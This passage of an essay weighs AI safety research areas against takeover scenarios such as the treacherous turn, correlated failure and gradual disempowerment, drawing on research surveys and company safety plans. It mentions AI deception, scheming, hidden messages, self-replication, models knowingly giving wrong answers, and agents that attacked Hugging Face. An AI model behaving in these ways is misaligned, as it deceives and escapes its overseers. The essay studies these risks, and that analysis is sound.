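| Oversight of systems smarter than their overseers | People can reliably judge work they could not do themselves | Somewhat | Somewhat | Strongly | Somewhat | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | Developers can prevent harm from many AI systems acting at once | Little | Strongly | Somewhat | Little | Somewhat |
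| Research on social and economic effects | Governments know how to keep people influential and society resilient, and do it | Little | Somewhat | Somewhat | Strongly | Strongly |
| Proposals to slow development | The leading developers all slow down, and inspectors can check | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

These ratings are rough judgements, and they don't account for how likely each line of research is to succeed. A row with several strong effects is therefore not necessarily where another researcher would help most.

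### What success would and would not prevent

Alignment training tries to give a model the right goals, and auditing checks whether it has them. Complete success would remove the misaligned goals that single-system takeover and correlated failure both need. It is less clear whether success would prevent proxy failure, because a developer can intend the wrong thing, and a model that faithfully maximises reported profit may have the goal its owner chose. Gradual disempowerment doesn't need misaligned AI, and success might bring it forward, since owners will hand work to a reliable system sooner than to an unreliable one. Criminals with obedient models could still cause much of the damage that leads to accumulative collapse.

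Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to find out what it is computing. They could reveal a hidden goal, but a company would still have to believe the finding and give up a profitable product. Interpretability would also help against proxy failure, for example by showing that an AI accountant internally represents its figures as misleading. It would reveal very little about whether a government still depends on its citizens for tax revenue.

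Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, break into a power grid or help someone make a weapon. An annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, describes such tests as "a barometer for risk" and does not list any core alignment problem that they would solve. They are useful if someone has prepared a response to a bad result. They could reduce the risk of accumulative collapse by identifying models that criminals would want. But a model that can replace every accountant in a country might pass all of these tests, because they do not cover ordinary skills such as accountancy.

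Research on oversight includes debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. If debate works, it would close the gap between work that looks good and work that is good, which proxy failure depends on. It would do less against a treacherous turn, because a system waiting for a chance to turn against people does honest work in the meantime. Reliable advice would help people notice gradual disempowerment, but they would still need enough influence to act on it.

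Multi-agent safety deals with AI systems that collude, fight or get in each other's way. It would help greatly against correlated failure only if it covered systems that turn on people at the same time without communicating, as in the example of the employee whose chance of success suddenly rises. It would also stop AI systems from amplifying each other's faults in a crisis, though frightened people could still make the crisis worse. It would help less against a lone superintelligence, which would have no other AI system to collude with.

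Success is hardest to define for research on social and economic effects, because a study of wages or elections changes nothing until a government acts on it. If governments did act, people would keep their leverage over employers and officials, and hospitals could keep running through a cyberattack. Better backups would give people a chance to recover when many AI systems failed together, but would not protect anyone from a machine that could overpower every government.

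Slowing development gives researchers time to work on everything else, but it prevents very little by itself. An agreement that slowed the training of new models but let companies keep selling existing ones would delay a single-system takeover more than an accumulative collapse, because the collapse depends on how widely people use AI as well as on how capable it is.

### Counting papers and people

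Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the broadest recent list of who is working on what. It groups about 800 links by research agenda and estimates the number of full-time staff for many of the agendas. Its entries add up to the following totals.

| Area | Papers and other outputs | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment during training | 18 | More than 500 for all iterative alignment |
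| Interpretability | 202 | About 380 to 930 |
| Evaluations | 183 | More than 340 |
| AI control | 22 | 5 to 50 |
| Using AI to supervise or align AI | 25 | 20 to 80, leaving out debate |
| Multi-agent work | 62 | 40 to 65 |

Iterative alignment means adjusting a model, looking at how it behaves and adjusting it again. Researchers working on AI control start by assuming that a model is misaligned and look for ways to get useful work out of it safely.

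The ranking of research areas depends heavily on whether we count papers or people. Multi-agent work has more than three times as many outputs as alignment training but only about a tenth as many staff. The people who train commercial models mostly improve products and publish little, so the largest group by staff ranks as the smallest by papers.

The totals are also imprecise because they include some people and papers more than once. At least three works appear twice in the multi-agent section alone. Arb Research's team spent about two hours on each entry and did not specialise in most of the subjects. The review names many funders but rarely gives amounts, so readers cannot use it to compare spending by area. It estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies.

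An older count shows how recent some of these areas are. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback in training, 24% about interpretability, 13% about robustness to unusual inputs and 11% about safety evaluations. It found no papers on multi-agent safety or on controlling untrusted AI.

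The two counts of multi-agent work, zero and then 62 outputs a year later, aren't directly comparable, so they don't show how much the field grew. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers from three companies, while Arb Research included work by academics, charities and bloggers. Delaney and colleagues also put each paper in a single category, and noted that DeepMind had published work on interactions between AI agents that wasn't specifically about safety. Companies may also have kept some research private.

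Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies have reason to study, to allow for unpublished work. They considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's behaviour, began as a safety technique, but companies had a commercial reason to develop it because it also makes chatbots more helpful. They had much less reason to work on multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues expected research on multi-agent safety, AI that is safe by design and "model organisms" (simple models deliberately made deceptive for study) to progress slowly without outside support.

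They seem to have been too pessimistic about model organisms. In 2025, Arb Research listed 17 outputs on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. OpenAI researchers produced some of these outputs. A surprising result can evidently attract people to a subject faster than commercial incentives would suggest.

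### What the categories leave out

Neither count measures how much research would help prevent accumulative collapse. Arb Research excluded misuse, policy, resilience and indirect risks. Delaney and colleagues left out work on governance and on protecting society from AI that companies have already released. Neither count would include an economist who studies AI and wages or an engineer who protects a power grid from hackers. People who call their work "AI safety" might therefore neglect the gradual scenarios even if researchers in general do not.

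Even within these reviews, a paper's category may not show its purpose. Arb Research files *Gradual Disempowerment* in its multi-agent section, under the heading "Aligned to who?", although much of the paper is about economics and politics. *Agentic Interpretability: A Strategy Against Gradual Disempowerment* appears under interpretability, so counting every interpretability paper as an attempt to catch a deceptive superintelligence would misclassify it.

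The website of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 183 outputs on evaluations. In 57 of them, researchers attack current models to see what goes wrong. Another 34 cover general capabilities, and 48 test for deception, scheming, deliberate underperformance, awareness of being in a test, hidden messages or self-replication. A model would need several of these abilities to hide its intentions until it could take over, so about a quarter of the work on evaluations is relevant to the treacherous turn, whether it involves one system or many.

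### What Google DeepMind assumes

Google DeepMind's published plan is unusually clear about which futures it covers. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list four background assumptions:

1. Nothing fundamental will stop AI at human level.
2. Powerful AI systems could plausibly arrive by 2030.
3. Automated research could plausibly start a runaway loop in which AI keeps speeding up AI progress.
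4. General capabilities will not jump suddenly if the inputs to them, such as computing power and research effort, rise fairly gradually.

The fourth assumption concerns research inputs and doesn't limit how much can change in a month. Suppose each doubling of inputs adds five points to an index of capability. If inputs double once a year, developers have a year to test each five-point step. If AI systems doing research then cause inputs to double every week, developers have a week. Progress is equally continuous in both cases by Shah and colleagues' definition, but the second would feel sudden to almost everyone. Shah and colleagues recognise this problem and propose letting AI take over more of the safety work.

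They have therefore given up one part of the classic scenario, the unexplained leap from harmless to overwhelming, but they still consider a very fast takeoff possible. Their plan covers AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave new dangers from superintelligence and goals that drift over time to future research.

Shah and colleagues sort risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrate on the first two. Mistakes occur when an AI system causes harm without knowing it, and they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most of these. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm.

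The plan leaves out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. That is a sensible reason for a company to divide up the work, but it excludes almost all of gradual disempowerment and of the part of the Production Web that comes from competition. The plan does cover most of Christiano's story of the factories and auditors. One of its examples of misalignment is an AI that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, although the AI knows they are wrong.

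The same boundary separates the International AI Safety Report's active and passive loss of control. Shah and colleagues explicitly count unintended, active loss of control as misalignment. Passive loss, in which people hand decisions over to AI, mostly fits their description of structural risk. A company could therefore carry out their whole plan successfully and still contribute to passive loss of control.

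Google DeepMind also funds research that the plan doesn't cover. Arb Research lists the company among the funders of four of the six multi-agent agendas, including work on how AI should reflect the values of different communities. Shah and colleagues also point out that their technical work could help with structural risks. For example, if developers can train a model to follow any standard they choose, governments can require standards that are too vague to write as software.

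### What OpenAI assumes

*How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a "discontinuous moment", but now expects the first AGI to be one of a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI did arrive in a single leap, developers could only practise for that moment and treat weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it delayed the release of GPT-2. Continuous progress would let them learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI calls its method of releasing systems, observing what happens and applying the lessons "iterative deployment".

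Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in this statement. He also thought the statement favored releasing a model unless there was overwhelming proof of immediate danger. In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, found OpenAI's claims about the pace of progress confusing and argued that the company's plan for superintelligence rests on assumptions it has not proved.

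OpenAI no longer assumes a decisive jump in capability, but continuous progress doesn't remove the first critical try that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about. Iterative deployment works only if people survive each failure long enough to learn from it, and continuous progress doesn't mean every mistake will be reversible.

Iterative deployment also teaches developers more about some scenarios than about others. A company can find out within days that its model deletes customers' files. If the model weakens workers' bargaining power, the effect might take ten years to appear, and economists would disagree about the cause. The company might have considered each release in those ten years a success.

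### One model at a time

Kulveit and colleagues claim that fears of misuse and of an abrupt takeover motivate most work on AI risk. Evidence from companies supports the claim about misuse. Shah and colleagues make misuse one of their two priorities, and companies employ many people to block dangerous requests. Arb Research counts more than 100 full-time staff working on such safeguards, and its count excludes most other work on misuse.

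Whether the claim is right about takeover depends on what "abrupt" describes. If it describes AI capability, the claim looks out of date. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both plan for continuous progress, and according to Arb Research, people who do iterative alignment assume that "things are generally smooth". If "abrupt" describes the moment when AI systems turn against people, the claim is more accurate, because research on scheming and deception addresses that moment. But correlated failure is also abrupt in this sense, so the claim no longer applies only to a lone superintelligence.

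Another possibility is that researchers no longer assume superintelligence would emerge suddenly, but still picture it as a single system. Some of their language fits this. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists "orthodox" alignment problems and sorts research agendas by which of them they could help solve. It connects 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and six to the difficulty of building AI that accepts correction. Other problems on the list have names such as "Superintelligence can fool human supervisors", which suggest a single machine overseen by people.

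Companies' procedures have the same focus. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. A company can hardly do otherwise, since it can't access the weights of its rivals' models and has no authority over how others use them.

Research on a single model can also help with scenarios that involve many systems. A company that runs 10,000 copies of a model can fix a bad goal in all of them by fixing it once, so this research can do a great deal to prevent correlated failure, as much, according to the table, as it does to prevent single-system takeover. It misses interactions between copies, between different companies' models, and between AI and institutions. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they knew on a message board, and testing one agent at a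 time would not have shown what they would do with that shared knowledge.

The alternative claim is therefore nearly right, but "single model" would be more accurate than "single system". The focus on a single model seems to come at least as much from how companies organise their work as from belief in the classic scenario.

### What moved in 2026

In 2026, companies had to start monitoring models over longer stretches of work. OpenAI described an example that July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A few people at the company had been using a model that could work on a problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered, so the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

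OpenAI concluded that the episode supported iterative deployment. In a sense it did, because the company found the problems while few people were using the model. But tests before deployment had missed them, so much depended on catching them in use. Monitoring a whole sequence of actions helps address single-system takeover and correlated failure, because a system can do something harmful in 50 steps that each look innocent, though this monitoring still covers only one company's model.

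Safety cases, another proposal, could in principle cover more scenarios. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. The developer has to make the argument, without waiting for someone else to prove the system dangerous. This would answer part of Brundage's complaint, because a lack of evidence would count against release.

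Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the first, the developer shows that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm. In the second, the model has that ability, and the developer uses the results of determined attempts to break its safeguards to argue that they are good enough. The first kind stops working as models improve. The second requires the developer to get from a result like "our testers needed three weeks to break this" to the conclusion that "the risk to the public is acceptably low". That inference is difficult, and Shah and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how to make it.

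Which scenarios a safety case covers depends mostly on how broadly the developer describes the system's context. For example, a bank might argue that its trading AI is safe because human traders at other banks will notice and exploit its errors. The argument could be sound at first, but it would fail once every other bank had bought a similar AI, even if nobody had changed the first bank's system. A regulator that required a new safety case whenever the surroundings changed, rather than only when the model did, would begin to address correlated failure and accumulative collapse.

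No company can carry out a proposal to pace AI development by itself. If one developer slows down and four carry on, the main result may be a change in who is ahead. Any serious proposal has to deal with competition between developers, which makes it more like Critch's agreements between companies and countries than like work on a single model. It could still leave out the gradual scenarios, because an agreement might limit how fast AI capabilities grow without covering how much of the economy or the state people hand over to AI that already exists.

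*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026), an international agenda from July, gives some sign that priorities are widening. Its chapter on risk assessment has separate sections on loss of control and on downstream impacts. Its chapter on development is more traditional, with sections on defining the system's purpose, building the system and checking that it works as specified. However, widening an agenda is easier than reallocating a budget, and no count of staff or spending for 2026 yet shows that researchers have changed what they work on.

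### The case for the present balance

Focusing on individual models is easier to defend than the table may suggest, because one kind of failure contributes to several scenarios. In the 2020 survey, the median respondent assigned half of the total risk to single-system takeover, correlated failure and proxy failure combined. Better alignment could reduce all three and could indirectly help with the other scenarios, since honest AI advisers are one of the main reasons for hope in gradual disempowerment.

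Work on models is also more likely to produce results that researchers can check. They can train a model, measure whether it lies less and publish the method within months, and a company can adopt it without new legislation. A researcher studying whether AI will make governments less responsive to voters may have to wait for several elections. Long waits are a problem if powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so Shah and colleagues favour methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training.

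*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures, including how well they follow their written specifications. The graphs are fake, as the title says, and illustrate an opinion. The essay also concludes that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the higher stakes, and that researchers have not fully solved problems such as making models resist deliberate attacks. If both points are right, there is good reason to put more people on alignment, because the work is succeeding but too slowly.

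### The case for moving some of it

Even if a problem that causes three scenarios deserves most of the effort, the next researcher may contribute more by working on another problem. Suppose that a field's progress rises with the logarithm of its staff, so that going from 50 people to 100 adds as much as going from 500 to 1,000. One more person then adds about ten times as much to a field of 50 as to a field of 500. By Arb Research's figures, multi-agent work has roughly 50 people and iterative alignment roughly 500. Alignment would still be the better choice if it were more than ten times as important or as tractable, which is possible, but its supporters would have to argue for a ratio that high.

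Companies also have reason to pay for alignment, since customers want models that follow instructions. They have much less reason to find out whether their products weaken democracy. A charity that funds one more alignment researcher may be paying for work that a company would have funded a year later.

Success in aligning single models could even make some scenarios more likely. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that competition would still push people towards gradual disempowerment after developers had solved alignment. Reliable AI would remove one of the strongest practical reasons for keeping people in charge, which is that they have to correct AI's mistakes. This suggests that work on institutions should not wait until alignment is finished.

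The success test also assumed that every developer uses the results, which may be its least realistic assumption. "We're only as safe as the least safe model," Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI told more than 300 researchers at the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*. This overstates the risk a little, because a weak, badly aligned model may do limited harm, and safer models could help contain it. But if four of the five leading developers adopt a perfect method and the fifth does not, the fifth could still build the system that takes over. Getting the last developer to adopt the method is a problem of incentives and law, which more research on the other four companies' models won't solve.

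These arguments favour adding people to the smaller fields more than taking them from the larger one. Shah and colleagues argue convincingly that a developer should start with its own models. That reasoning doesn't apply to universities, charities and governments, which employ most of the economists, lawyers and political scientists needed to study the gradual scenarios. If these institutions mainly fund the work companies already do, structural risks will be outside the scope of everyone's research.
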